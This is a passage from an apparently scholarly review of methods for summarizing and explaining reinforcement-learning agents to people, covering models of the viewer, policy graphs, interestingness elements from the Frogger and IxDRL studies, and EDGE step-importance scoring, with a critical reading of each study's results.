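People did well on a manoeuvre if they had seen an example of it. If they had seen only the opposite manoeuvre, they did worse than if they had seen neither. For instance, someone who had watched the car merge ahead tended to think it would always merge ahead. Huang and colleagues therefore changed the algorithm so that, once new examples stopped adding much to the viewer's belief in the true reward, it added examples of any manoeuvre not yet shown.

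They tested this on 63 more people, 53 of whom passed the check. The best model's examples with full coverage now beat the original random examples (p = 0.049), but random examples with full coverage did not (p = 0.159), which suggests that the model of the viewer also helps. The evidence is weak, because the general effect of coverage fell just short of significance (p = 0.07) and, as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, the 0.049 is not corrected for the number of comparisons.

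The errors also fit poorly with the theory behind the method. In the invented case, a viewer who has seen only the wide gap still thinks that w could be 1 or 2, so they should be unsure what the car will do at the narrow gap. Many participants instead seem to have expected the same manoeuvre again, which looks more like copying than inferring a reward function.

### Viewers who copy

In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared a viewer who infers the agent's rewards with one who imitates, predicting that the agent will do whatever it did in the most similar situation shown. After watching the courier robot keep left at its doorway, a viewer who infers rewards may predict that it will keep right at a door on the right, while one who imitates will predict that it keeps left there too.

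Lage and colleagues wrote the problem in a form that fits either viewer. Choose a set T of k state-action pairs that maximises

ρ(π̂(T, M), π*)

where π* is the agent's policy, M is the model of the viewer, π̂(T, M) is the policy that this viewer would reconstruct from the summary, and ρ measures how similar the two policies are. For the imitating viewer, they linked states in a network according to similarity and let each known action spread to its neighbours. The algorithm then added, one at a time, the example that left the fewest wrong predictions elsewhere.

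Lage and colleagues simulated both viewers in three domains: a small *Pac-Man* game, a gridworld where the agent moves between coloured tiles that carry different rewards, and a simulator of HIV treatment where the agent switches two drugs on or off in response to six blood measurements. The table gives the share of unseen states in which each simulated viewer predicted the right action from the summaries that the researchers later showed to people.

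| Domain | Summary built for | Imitating viewer | Reward-inferring viewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIV | Imitating viewer | 89% | 44% |
| HIV | Reward-inferring viewer | 76% | 91% |
| Gridworld | Imitating viewer | 63% | 20% |
| Gridworld | Reward-inferring viewer | 24% | 91% |

A summary built for the wrong viewer can be nearly useless. In the gridworld, where there were five actions to choose from, mismatched viewers did about as well as someone guessing. Lage and colleagues selected these summaries because they show the pattern clearly. In the wider set of simulations, matching the summary to the viewer was also usually best, though in a couple of cases a mismatched summary did about as well.

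In the human study, 147 people each saw one summary from the HIV or gridworld domain, predicted the agent's action in nine new states and explained how they had decided. In the HIV domain, 78% described some form of imitation, such as looking for similar blood-test results, and only one person described inferring what the treatments were for. Participants predicted 45% of actions correctly from the summary built for imitators and 33% from the other one (p < 0.001), compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

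This result fits the theory, but the two summaries also differed in format. The one for imitators contained 12 separate states, while the one for reward-inferrers grouped its states into three-step sequences, in which neighbouring steps tend to be similar. People may have done better with the separate states simply because those states covered a wider range of patients.

In the gridworld, however, the type of summary made no difference (38% and 37% correct). When participants described their reasoning, 27% described inferring rewards, 15% described imitation, and the others were too vague to classify. Those who described inferring rewards got 66% right, against 27% for those who described imitating, but even they did no better with the summary built for them. So the model of the viewer predicted who would do well, but it didn't help to choose better examples.

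People also paid attention to things that neither model included. Some gridworld participants thought the agent was heading for the middle of the screen, although the instructions said it responded only to tile colour. In the HIV domain, some compared the overall shape of the bar charts.

### Serving an unknown viewer

A designer who doesn't know how the viewer will reason can look for a summary that works for both kinds of viewer. The same team tried this in a companion paper, *Toward Robust Policy Summarization* (Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues, 2019). In *Pac-Man* and the HIV simulator, some summaries worked better than others for a viewer who reasoned differently from the one they were built for. In *Pac-Man*, for example, a summary built for a reward-inferring viewer was more useful to an imitating one when it used two-step clips instead of longer ones. In the gridworld, the team found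 no summary that served both viewers well. These tests were all simulations, so it remains unclear whether the more robust summaries would help people.

The other option is to find out what the viewer currently believes. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid mud. A viewer learns that the robot's reward function penalises mud, but not by how much, and may now expect the robot to take four extra steps as well. In fact the penalty for mud is only three times the penalty for a step, so the robot would go straight through. The four-step case is therefore a good next example, because it will contradict the viewer's expectation and put an upper limit on the penalty for mud.

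Lee and colleagues tested this idea on 216 people, who had to draw the robot's path in new environments. On hard tests, 44% of answers were correct with examples chosen to contradict expectations, compared with 37% for an earlier method that ignored the viewer's beliefs. On easy tests, the new examples did worse (83% against 90%), and the overall difference was not significant. Participants also found the new examples more tiring. Lee and colleagues suspect that the first few examples were too far from what people expected.

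In that experiment, the algorithm estimated the viewer's beliefs from the examples it had shown. A later system tests those beliefs during teaching and chooses further examples based on the answers. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) reports that this reduced the regret in people's test answers by 43% compared with a baseline. Regret is the reward the robot would lose by following the path the person predicted instead of its own.

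All of this work on delivery robots still assumes that people infer rewards. Narayan (2025) offers some support for this in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, a study in which 25 people explained their predictions about two robots in small grid games. The fifteen who mostly talked about the costs of different features and the trade-offs between them generally predicted better than the rest. The comparison is weak because the other ten people fell into four very small groups, and the results supported none of Narayan's six hypotheses about teaching methods. The games also revolve around trade-offs between a few visible features, which invites this kind of reasoning in a way that HIV treatment doesn't, at least for people without medical training.

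Qian, Huang and Unhelkar (2024), in *PPS*, avoid the question of rewards by modelling the viewer's beliefs about the policy itself. They begin with a list of policies that the viewer might have in mind. For a rescue robot with four jobs to do, the list contains the 24 possible orders. The system then works in rounds:

1. It asks the viewer what the robot will do in a few states, choosing the questions whose answers best reveal which policy the viewer is imagining.
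2. It updates its estimate of how strongly the viewer believes in each policy on the list.
3. It shows the examples that should most increase the viewer's belief in the real policy, with an allowance for the chance that the viewer misunderstands an example.

In a test with 30 university students, the 15 who received personalised examples scored higher than the others on questions about the robot's aims, such as the order of its jobs. They scored 88% against 77% for the rescue robot, and 86% against 71% for a robot that had to find its way to a charging point. They also scored higher when predicting single actions, but Qian and colleagues single out the improvement on questions about aims as the significant one.

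The quizzes were less accurate at identifying what people believed than these scores might suggest. In an online study, Qian and colleagues told 33 people what the robot was trying to do, then checked whether the system could work out from their answers which policy they had in mind. It identified the right policy for 12 people in the rescue task and two in the navigation task, though it often chose a very similar one. Part of the failure arose because some participants had clearly not taken in the description. The method also can't correct a misconception that nobody thought to include in the list.

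Teaching a reward function has a further limitation that better models of the viewer won't remove: whoever chooses the examples must already know the reward function. Huang and colleagues also assume that the car always does what its reward function recommends. A trained agent often doesn't. If it usually drives well but has never learned to handle roundabouts, the examples that best convey its reward function will be ones in which it pursues that reward competently, and the roundabouts will be left out. The viewer will then understand what the designers wanted better than what the agent does. Imitation-based summaries and the system of Qian and colleagues are safer in this respect because they aim to convey the policy, including its mistakes. (Some different reward functions also produce the same behaviour everywhere. This matters to anyone who wants to discover an agent's goal, but not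 to a viewer who only wants to predict it.)

### Replacing the examples with a graph

Viewers have to generalise from selected examples themselves. Another approach is to generalise for them by condensing the whole record into a small model of the policy. Saulières lists nine papers that use a graph as this model. In most of them, each node stands for a group of similar states and each arrow for an action and the change that follows. Such a graph can show how often the agent ends up in each group of states, which clips can't. That could help stop viewers from reading too much into a single capture by a ghost, a problem Amir and Amir noticed.

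Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, build a graph from logged steps, a policy that always takes the same action in a given state, and the agent's state values. They describe each state with yes-or-no features. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Discard every logged step in which the agent did something that its current policy would not do. This makes old training logs usable.
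2. Put the remaining states into groups according to the action the agent takes.
3. Within each group, measure how much each feature matters to the state value.
4. Find the feature that matters most in any group and split that group in two, one half with the feature and one without it. Repeat until no feature matters more than a chosen threshold.
5. Turn each group into a node, and label each arrow with the share of steps that lead from one node to the other.

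The importance of a feature in step 3 is the difference it makes to the average state value, multiplied by a term for how evenly it divides the group:

I = |V̄(with) − V̄(without)| × √(p(with) × p(without))

Topin and Veloso tested the algorithm on a simulated factory in which an agent must make an item from parts that may themselves need other parts. In one graph, a single node covered every state in which the agent held parts 2 and 3, and in those states the agent always made item 1. Someone who knew the production rules could check this quickly. The largest factory had over a billion states, yet the number of nodes grew more slowly than the number of items.

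The grouping tends to lose rare situations, among other information. A feature that changes the average value by 4 and splits a group in half has an importance of 2, but one that changes it by the same amount in only 1% of the group has an importance of about 0.4. With a threshold of 1, which Topin and Veloso used in the factory, the algorithm would split the group on the first feature but not on the second, so the rare situation would stay mixed in with the rest of the group.

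The graph can also omit what is at stake. Suppose the courier robot always kept left and its Q-values stayed the same. The state value would then be 8 in the corridor, at the stair edge and at the doorway, so no feature would affect it, and the whole building would become one node labelled "keep left". That graph would predict the robot's actions perfectly but would not show the stairs.

Finally, the graph shows where the agent goes from a node without taking into account how it got there. Suppose half of the courier's trips through the corridor start at the lift and always continue to the doorway, while the other half start at the mail room and always continue to the stairs. The graph will show a 50% chance of each destination. Anyone tracing a path through it will conclude that trips from the lift often lead to the stairs, which never happens. In the factory, the graph's predictions were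 consistently right when each action had only one possible outcome, but when chance played a part, predictions became steadily less accurate for steps further ahead.

Topin and Veloso had not yet tested their graphs on people, and a list of feature values is hard for a non-specialist to follow. *CAPS* (McCalmon, Le and colleagues, 2022) is aimed at ordinary users. It groups states with a clustering algorithm and describes each group in a sentence. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) has people define the features in advance, so that the graph can answer questions in plain language, such as when the agent takes a certain action. The graph records how often each action and each next state follow a given state. An analyst can estimate those frequencies from a log without Q-values, but the graph cannot show a distinction that nobody defined.

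Deciding which states count as the same is even harder for language-model agents. *GraphACM* (2026) merges several runs of the same task into one graph to show where they agree and differ. An agent may have the same file open in two runs but have read the error message explaining what is wrong with the file in only one of them. The method therefore defines a state by both the current environment and what the agent has learned so far, and this definition must be rewritten for each benchmark.

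## Combining several measures of interest: frequency, certainty, value and sequence

If a HIGHLIGHTS summary shows the courier robot only at the stair edge, the owner learns that the robot copes with stairs, but not how it behaves in the corridor, where it spends 90% of its time, or at the doorway, where it has almost no experience.

Sequeira and Gervasio make this complaint more generally. Someone about to hand a task to an agent may want to know what it usually does, where it gets into trouble, whether it recovers and which parts of the task need more training. One score can't pick out moments that show all of this. A selection can also mislead if it includes only an agent's best moments, because viewers won't see what it still has to learn, or only its worst, which can make a strong agent look much the same as a hopeless one. Sequeira and Gervasio therefore propose several measures, each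 meant to show a different side of the agent.

Frost and colleagues cite a user study by Anderson and colleagues that reached a similar conclusion about other kinds of explanation. No single kind suited every case, and people understood the agent best when they had several.

### The data and the elements

Sequeira, Yeh and Gervasio (2019), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning through Introspection*, set out an early version of the framework with three levels: measures of the task, measures of the agent's behaviour, and measures that combine the two. Sequeira and Gervasio later tested seven kinds of moment on people. They call these "interestingness elements" and calculate them from four sets of numbers:

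- n(s), n(s, a) and n(s, a, s′) count how often the agent visited a state, took a given action there, and then arrived in a given next state.
- P̂(s′ | s, a) = n(s, a, s′) / n(s, a) estimates the chance that the action leads to that next state.
- Q(s, a) is the agent's own Q-value.
- V(s) = maxₐ Q(s, a) is the state value, which here means the value of the best action and not the average over the policy.

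Two of the elements are frequent and infrequent states, the ones with the highest and lowest visit counts. Frequent states show typical behaviour. Infrequent states are harder to interpret because a state can be rare for several reasons. The agent may never have explored that part of the task, or it may have learned to avoid it after a very bad experience there. The environment may also seldom produce the state.

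The next two are certain and uncertain executions. They depend on how evenly the agent spread its choices over the N available actions:

ξ(s) = −Σₐ p(a | s) ln p(a | s) / ln N, where p(a | s) = n(s, a) / n(s)

This measure is entropy divided by its largest possible value, so it runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means a perfectly even spread. Sequeira and Gervasio interpret an even spread as a sign that the agent doesn't know what to do and may need help or more training.

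A state s is a local minimum if V(s) ≤ V(s′) for every state s′ that followed it in the record, and a local maximum if V(s) ≥ V(s′) for every such s′. At the local maxima for the best *Frogger* agent in the study, the frog was on a log facing a lilypad, the goal of the game. The local minima included the moments when a new frog appeared at the bottom of the screen.

The last element is a sequence that starts at a minimum and ends at a maximum. The method draws a graph of all the observed transitions and uses a version of Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm to find the likeliest route from the minimum to each maximum. The probability of a route is the product of the probabilities of its steps:

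p(route) = ∏ₜ p(aₜ | sₜ₋₁) × P̂(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ)

If a route has two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, the agent will follow it 72% of the time (0.9 × 0.8). The accepted manuscript appears to print a sum instead of a product, but that would give 1.7, which can't be a probability. The method then chooses the maximum with the highest p × V.

Multiplying probability by value works badly when values are negative. Suppose two maxima are both worth −10, and the agent reaches one with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The products are −9 and −1, so the rule picks the route the agent is less likely to take.

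### Scoring the courier robot

| State | Visits | Evenness | Value of best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 90 | 1 | 8 |
| Stair edge | 8 | 0.63 | 8 |
| Doorway | 2 | 0 | 8 |

The corridor is the most frequent state and the most "uncertain", while the doorway is the least frequent and the most "certain". A summary showing both extremes of each measure would therefore include the corridor and the doorway twice each and leave out the stairs. The value elements don't help, because the best action is worth 8 everywhere and each place counts as both a minimum and a maximum. Sequeira and Gervasio acknowledge this problem for agents whose state values are all high. Using several measures doesn't guarantee that any of them will pick out the most dangerous place.

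The evenness scores are also misleading. The robot varies its actions in the corridor because the choice hardly matters there. An owner who followed the suggested interpretation would spend time training it in the corridor, where it already has plenty of experience from 90 visits. The doorway gets a score of 0, the best possible for certainty, after only two visits. A robot that chose at random would take the same action on both visits one time in three, and would then also score 0. Two visits can never give a score above 0.63, so this measure makes agents look more certain in the states they have visited least.

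The *Frogger* agents probably spread their choices evenly across moves for several reasons. The best agent's most uncertain states had the frog trapped by cars near the edge of the road, where every move was perhaps about equally bad. Another agent, which had learned to avoid the river, was very uncertain on the logs. It had little experience of them, which may well be why it spread its choices evenly there.

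Sequeira and Gervasio counted actions from training as well as testing, and argue that this captures situations that were hard to learn. This is reasonable, because an agent whose preferred action kept changing during training will show an even spread of actions. Visit counts can help to interpret that spread, which is more likely to reflect indifference between actions after thousands of visits than after ten. But this requires looking at both measures for the same state, and the viewers in the study saw unlabelled clips.

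### Keeping the clips varied

The framework prefers states near the extremes of a measure, such as the most frequent ones. Once it has its full number of clips, k, it considers each new candidate together with the existing ones and keeps the k clips that maximise

(largest distance between any two clips) × (smallest distance between any two clips)

Suppose a summary holds three clips, at 0, 0.1 and 1 on some scale, and its score is the largest distance between any two clips multiplied by the smallest. The score is 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. Replacing the clip at 0.1 with a new one at 0.5 would raise it to 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the new clip takes its place. Two identical clips would make the score zero. Unlike HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, this formula uses only distance, not importance.

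The user therefore has to choose a sensible distance measure. For *Frogger*, Sequeira and Gervasio used the difference in game score, so that the clips would show the agent at various stages of the game. By this measure, two clips of the same manoeuvre count as different if the agent had more points the second time.

### The Frogger study

In *Frogger*, the player has to get frogs across a road full of cars and then across a river by jumping between floating logs. Two frogs on the lilypads complete a level, and the next level is faster. A player has three lives and 100 moves per level. Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents, two of them with deliberate flaws:

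- The tuned agent could see cars at a moderate distance, which the researchers had adjusted until it played well.
- The far-sighted agent could see cars from much further away. This made it overcautious, and it often ran out of moves.
- The water-fearing agent lost 10,000 points for dying in the river, where the others lost 200. A lilypad was worth only 5,000, so it learned never to jump towards the logs.

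The table shows how they did over 2,000 test games each.

| Agent | Average level | Lives lost in river | Lives lost to cars | Lives lost to move limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | 4.6 | 2,395 | 1,051 | 14 |
| Far-sighted | 2.0 | 411 | 888 | 3,027 |
| Water-fearing | 1.0 | 0 | 3,604 | 2,396 |

The researchers calculated the elements from all 4,000 games each agent played in training and testing, but took the clips only from the test games, so that viewers wouldn't mistake early experiments for lasting weaknesses. Each clip was 21 steps long, or about five seconds.

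They made 11 types of summary. Six each contained four clips of a single element: maxima, minima, certain, uncertain, frequent or infrequent states. Three combined opposite extremes, with two clips of each. One mixed all six elements in six clips, and the last showed a single sequence of up to 80 steps from a minimum to a maximum.

Sequeira and Gervasio recruited 82 participants online. Each saw six of the 11 types of summary, with the three agents side by side. The researchers called the agents "players" in the instructions so that participants would think they were watching humans. For each agent, participants said where in the game it spent most time and where it needed practice. They also rated whether it could reach advanced levels, whether it needed help, and how confident they were in their answers. The researchers dropped five people who had failed a quiz about the rules or rushed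 through the survey. Between 36 and 50 of the remaining 77 saw each type of summary.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the answers with the agents' records. For the questions about regions, the record was the share of time spent in each region or the number of deaths there. They turned the answers and the record into probability distributions and calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they are as different as possible. For the two overall ratings, they used the Hellinger distance, which has the same range. They also used the Jensen–Shannon divergence to check whether viewers judged correctly how the three agents compared with each other.

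### Which summaries gave an accurate picture

The table shows some of the results, and lower numbers mean more accurate answers. The first two columns are about how much help each agent needed, and the last two compare all three agents.

| Summary | Help: tuned | Help: far-sighted | Relative level | Relative need for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maxima | 0.31 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| Minima | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.53 |
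| Certain | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| Uncertain | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Frequent | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.73 |
| Infrequent | 0.11 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.03 |
| Maxima and minima | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Certain and uncertain | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Frequent and infrequent | 0.04 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| All six elements | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| One sequence | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.12 | 0.02 |

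Minima alone did badly in both comparisons. According to Sequeira and Gervasio, viewers underrated the tuned agent and thought the water-fearing agent had much the same limitations as the others. *I Don't Think So* points out a related weakness of summarising each agent separately. If two agents act alike in the selected states, their summaries will look alike even when their overall abilities are very different.

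But difficult moments were also informative. Clips of uncertain states gave one of the most accurate impressions of how much help the far-sighted agent needed, and a nearly perfect impression of where it spent its time (0.04). Sequeira and Gervasio argue that earlier work focused too much on moments when agents do well.

Pairing opposite extremes made summaries more dependable. None of the three pairs scored worse than 0.23 in either comparison between agents, while four of the six single elements scored worse than 0.25 in at least one. However, high-certainty states alone did as well as the best pair in these comparisons, which counts against the claim that showing only good moments misleads. Pairing could also make a summary worse. Maxima alone gave an almost perfect impression of where the tuned agent needed practice (0.01), but adding minima produced the worst result for that question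 and agent (0.47).

The combination of frequent and infrequent states was the best guide to where the agents needed practice, with an average divergence of 0.16 across the three agents, compared with 0.26 for the next best type. Someone who has only a log could use this combination, because counting visits doesn't require Q-values. Counting was easy here, though, since the tuned agent met only 348 distinct states. In a task where the same state almost never occurs twice, every state would be infrequent.

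A single sequence did surprisingly well for its length. Viewers could tell from it where the tuned agent spent its time and where it needed practice (0.01 for both), and they judged the agents' relative abilities fairly accurately. They were much worse at judging what level the far-sighted agent could reach (0.91). Every sequence ends in a favourable state, which may make an agent look better than it is if it often runs out of moves before reaching one.

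The mixture of all six elements gave viewers a poor sense of the agents' relative levels, although it had more clips than any other type of summary. Sequeira and Gervasio suspect that the variety of moments confused people, and that the clips of rare and uncertain situations made the agents look worse than they were. Viewers were least confident in their answers after the mixture and most confident after the single sequence. That difference was significant (p = 0.00075), but the overall effect of summary type on confidence (p = 0.047) did not meet the study's significance threshold of 0.01.

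The ranking is tentative. Summary type had significant effects on many of the answers, but Sequeira and Gervasio did not test whether one type was significantly more accurate than another. They chose the cut-offs for "high" and "low" divergence themselves, to pick out results of interest. Their conversion to probabilities is also exponential, so a region with a small lead can receive most of the probability. A high divergence may therefore mean only that viewers narrowly ranked the wrong region first.

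The study also didn't include random clips or HIGHLIGHTS summaries, so it can compare the elements with each other but can't show that any of them is better than these simpler methods. Four random clips would usually show common situations and occasionally a rare one, so they might do nearly as well as the frequency pair.

### The agent that avoided the water

Every summary seemed to fail for the water-fearing agent. The Hellinger distance was 0.99 for all 11 summary types on whether the agent could reach advanced levels, and 0.98 or 0.99 on whether it needed help. Sequeira and Gervasio attribute this to the agent's monotonous behaviour, which left little for the elements to capture.

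Most of this result is probably an artefact of the measure. The researchers treated the ratings and the record as two normal distributions, with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The distance H between them is given by

H² = 1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²)))

The water-fearing agent never got past the first level and lost all three lives in every game, so its record had no spread. As σ₂ approaches zero, so does the square root, and H approaches 1 whatever the means are. Even a summary that worked would therefore have been scored as a failure. For example, if the viewers' ratings had a standard deviation of 0.25 and the record one of 0.001, H would be 0.95 even if the viewers' average was exactly right.

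The comparison between agents is more informative and more favourable to the summaries. Sequeira and Gervasio identify the water-fearing agent as a source of serious error only for summaries showing minima (on both questions) and frequent states (on the need for help). With most of the other summary types, viewers seem to have placed this agent roughly where it belonged.

The scores for identifying where this agent needed practice are also flawed. They ranged from 0.44 to 0.80, but the researchers measured the need for practice by the number of deaths in each region, and an agent that never enters the river can't die there. They also write that the agent had the most difficulty jumping onto logs, so a viewer who correctly said it needed practice on the river would have received a lower accuracy score.

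These numbers do seem to reflect a real failure. Viewers thought the agent needed practice equally everywhere, when its main problem was that it would not cross the river, which isn't obvious from clips of a frog dodging cars and getting run over.

One element of the full framework did detect the problem, which the 11 types of video had not made clear, but Sequeira and Gervasio left it out of the user study. The designer lists the states that ought to be goals, and the method reports any local maximum in the agent's value estimates that isn't on the list. For *Frogger*, a maximum should have a lilypad directly ahead of the frog. All three of the water-fearing agent's maxima broke this rule, and none of the tuned and far-sighted agents' maxima did. The water-fearing agent's most valued state had water ahead, a car behind and the edge of the screen to the left. The check produces only a few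 lines of output, but it needs access to the agent's value estimates and a designer who can say what the goals are.

### Extending the measures to deep reinforcement learning

The original framework relies on tables of states, which is impractical for an agent that receives images or long lists of numbers. *Global and Local Analysis of Interestingness for Competency-Aware Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sequeira, Hostetler and Gervasio, 2022) replaced the tables with the outputs of the agent's neural networks. The 2023 toolkit, IxDRL, extended the list to seven measures, each of which scores every step, normally between −1 and 1.

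| Measure | How IxDRL calculates it |
|---|---|
| Value | State value, rescaled from lowest to highest |
| Confidence | 1 − 2 × evenness of the action probabilities |
| Goal conduciveness | How fast the state value is rising or falling |
| Incongruity | Reward plus discounted new state value, minus the previous state value |
| Riskiness | Best minus worst Q-value, or a substitute based on action probabilities |
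| Stochasticity | How widely the outcomes of the same action vary, according to the agent's models |
| Familiarity | How closely several separately trained models agree about what will happen next |

Familiarity helps distinguish indifference from ignorance. Models trained on many similar situations should make similar predictions, so if they disagree, the situation is probably unfamiliar to the agent. Sequeira and Gervasio tried this on an agent that controls a hopping one-legged robot. The agent performed very well and its average familiarity was close to 1, but its average confidence was only −0.8. Confidence in controlling the foot was lowest in mid-air, where, as they point out, moving the foot has little effect. So low confidence here meant that the choice hardly mattered, and the high familiarity shows that lack of experience wasn't the reason.

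Familiarity requires a set of models that predict the environment, and most agents don't have one. Of the three agents in the IxDRL experiments, only the hopping robot did.

The substitute for riskiness is less successful. If an algorithm has no Q-values, IxDRL uses the gap between the two most likely actions:

Riskiness = 2 × (highest probability − second-highest probability) − 1

Sequeira and Gervasio suggest that this may reveal situations where one action is much worse than the others. The courier robot's stair edge is such a situation, but the robot keeps left or right equally often, so the gap between its two most likely actions is zero and the score is −1. The harmless corridor also scores −1, and the doorway scores 1. The formula doesn't take the least likely action into account, so it can't detect a single terrible action when two others are equally good.

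### Grouping runs by their scores

An analyst who has a score for every step can compare whole runs instead of picking out clips. Sequeira and colleagues trained an agent on a combat task in the strategy game *StarCraft II*. Its main goal was to destroy an enemy command centre, and it could capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. Across 1,000 runs, it reached the main goal in 36%, lost all its units in 25% and ran out of time in the other 39%.

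They then grouped the runs using only the interestingness scores. Because runs differ in length and pace, they measured similarity with dynamic time warping, which can match a step in one run to one or more steps in another. A clustering algorithm then merged similar runs into progressively larger groups. The best division had eight groups, but one contained a single run, so they used the second-best, which had seven.

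The groups showed a weakness that the success rate doesn't. In three of them, the agent captured a building, received siege tanks and then let them wander. Those groups had average confidence scores between −0.25 and −0.37, while all the others were above zero. In two other groups, which had the highest average state values, the agent gained aircraft and used them to destroy the command centre. A designer could conclude that the agent uses aircraft well but needs more training with tanks.

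The results were less impressive in the game *Breakout*, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy a wall of bricks. Sequeira and Gervasio averaged each measure over a run, which discards the order of events, and divided the runs into five groups. Fourteen groups scored best on the standard measure of cluster quality, but five gave groups of more convenient sizes. One group contained 70 runs that all scored 359 points in 740 steps, and another contained 63 runs that all scored 37 points in 166 steps. The method didn't use the scores, but an analyst could have found the same groups by sorting the runs by score and length. Neither paper compares its groups with ones based on ordinary information such as scores, surviving units or actions, so it's unclear how much the interestingness measures add.

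### Finding the features responsible

A drop in confidence doesn't explain itself, so both papers go on to ask which features of the situation go with high and low scores. For the *StarCraft II* agent, the procedure has three steps:

1. Describe every step of the 1,000 runs with 529 readable features, such as the health of each side's forces and the distance to the command centre.
2. For each measure, train a separate model, made up of many small decision trees, to predict the score from these features.
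3. Use SHAP, a standard method for explaining predictions, to divide the credit for each prediction among the features.

SHAP values add up to the difference between a particular prediction and the average one. For example, if the average confidence is 0.6 and the model predicts −0.2 for some step, the features' contributions total −0.8. An analyst can average the SHAP values over many steps to see which features matter in general, or look at the values for a single unusual moment.

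As one would hope, the agent's state value generally depended most on how close the agent was to the command centre, whether it was attacking the centre, and how healthy the two forces were.

In the papers' example of a single moment, the agent suddenly lost confidence in using its aircraft about 85 steps into one run, although it was usually highly confident with them. The replay showed the aircraft turning away from the command centre while the ground troops attacked an enemy infantry unit, and the same change appeared in the SHAP values. Sequeira and colleagues conclude that the aircraft had to help the ground troops instead of attacking the main target. They found similar patterns in other moments of very low confidence, and suggest keeping ground troops out of fights once the agent has aircraft, or changing the reward function and retraining.

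However, SHAP explains the decision trees' predictions, and the trees only learn which features tend to accompany low confidence. The ground fighting may have caused the drop in confidence, or something else, such as the enemy's position, may have caused both. To find out, the researchers could have changed the ground fight in the simulator and checked whether confidence recovered, but they don't report such a test.

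The accuracy of the trees is also hard to judge. The researchers trained them on a random 80% of the steps and tested them on the other 20%, so steps from the same run were in both sets. Neighbouring steps are often nearly identical, which makes this test easier than predicting scores in a new run. Even so, the predictions for goal conduciveness and incongruity were too poor to use. Both measures depend on what happened over several steps, but each tree's input was a single step.

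Neither paper tested its analysis on people. Sequeira and Gervasio describe the IxDRL experiments as a necessary first step and intend the toolkit for designers who are experts in reinforcement learning. Saulières names IxDRL as the extension of the original framework. Nobody seems to have repeated the *Frogger* study with other games or agents, or to have tested the combined elements against the single score they were meant to improve on.

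## Choosing the steps and past experiences that produced the result

Sequeira and colleagues did not test experimentally whether the ground fighting caused their *StarCraft II* agent's drop in confidence. Other researchers define key moments by such tests. In their view, a step matters if a different action there would have changed the result, and a training experience matters if the agent would behave differently without it.

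The best argument for choosing moments by their effect on the result is that anyone with a simulator can check that effect. If someone claims that one move decided a game, a researcher can go back to that move, change it and play on to see whether the result changes. It is harder to check whether a clip is instructive, because that depends on who is watching, and the studies that measured it were mostly small and hard to interpret.

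Such an experiment, like the replays of Grushin and colleagues, doesn't depend on the agent's own estimates. Even if the courier robot rates the stairs as safe, it will soon fall when a researcher makes it act at random on them in a simulator.

### Predicting the result from the steps

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, looked for the steps that contribute most to an episode's final reward. They assumed access only to states, actions and rewards, so their method can run on logs. It trains a model to predict the final reward, then looks at how much weight the model gives to each step:

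1. A neural network reads the episode in order and turns each step into a list of numbers. A smaller network produces a similar list for the episode as a whole.
2. A Gaussian process, a statistical model in which similar inputs tend to have similar outputs, converts each step into a single number, f. It takes into account how similar the steps are to each other and how similar the episodes are.
3. A linear model predicts the final reward y from these numbers: y = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_T f_T + noise. (For games that end in a win or a loss, it predicts the probability of each.)
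4. The weight w of a step is its importance.

The weights are the same for every episode, so if step 150 has a large weight, it counts as important in every game, whatever is happening at the time. To explain a single game, Guo and colleagues suggest also including the steps that are highly correlated with the heavily weighted ones.

According to the supplement to *EDGE*, the model was trained on 21,500 to 31,900 episodes per game and then predicted the winner of new episodes with at least 99% accuracy in all three main test games.

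But a step can predict the result without affecting it. Suppose a courier robot makes 100 trips. On 20 of them it keeps right at the doorway and hits the frame, and on ten of those 20 the parcel falls off. Keeping left would have saved all ten parcels. Yet keeping right predicts failure much less accurately than the empty tray at the end of those ten trips, which predicts it perfectly. Predicting failure whenever the robot keeps right, and success otherwise, would be correct for 90 trips, which is no better than predicting success every time. A model trained to predict the result would therefore put its weight on the end of the trip, when the robot can no longer save the delivery.

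Something similar may have happened in *Pong*. In a game the agent lost, EDGE highlighted the last few steps, where the paddle misses the ball. Guo and colleagues conclude that the agent lost because it was out of position. That may be true, but the mistake that put it out of position could have come earlier.

### Testing importance by acting at random

Guo and colleagues knew that good predictions weren't enough, and they devised an experiment to test whether the chosen steps affect the result. Simply editing an action in the log would not work, because the states that follow would no longer make sense. They replay the game instead:

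1. Take the most important steps in a recorded episode, for example the top 10%, and find the longest unbroken run among them.
2. Replay the recorded actions up to the start of that run.
3. Make the agent act at random until the run ends.
4. Let the agent finish the game normally, and record how much the final reward has changed.

The fidelity score rewards a large change from a short run:

fidelity = log(|d| / d_max) − log(l / T)

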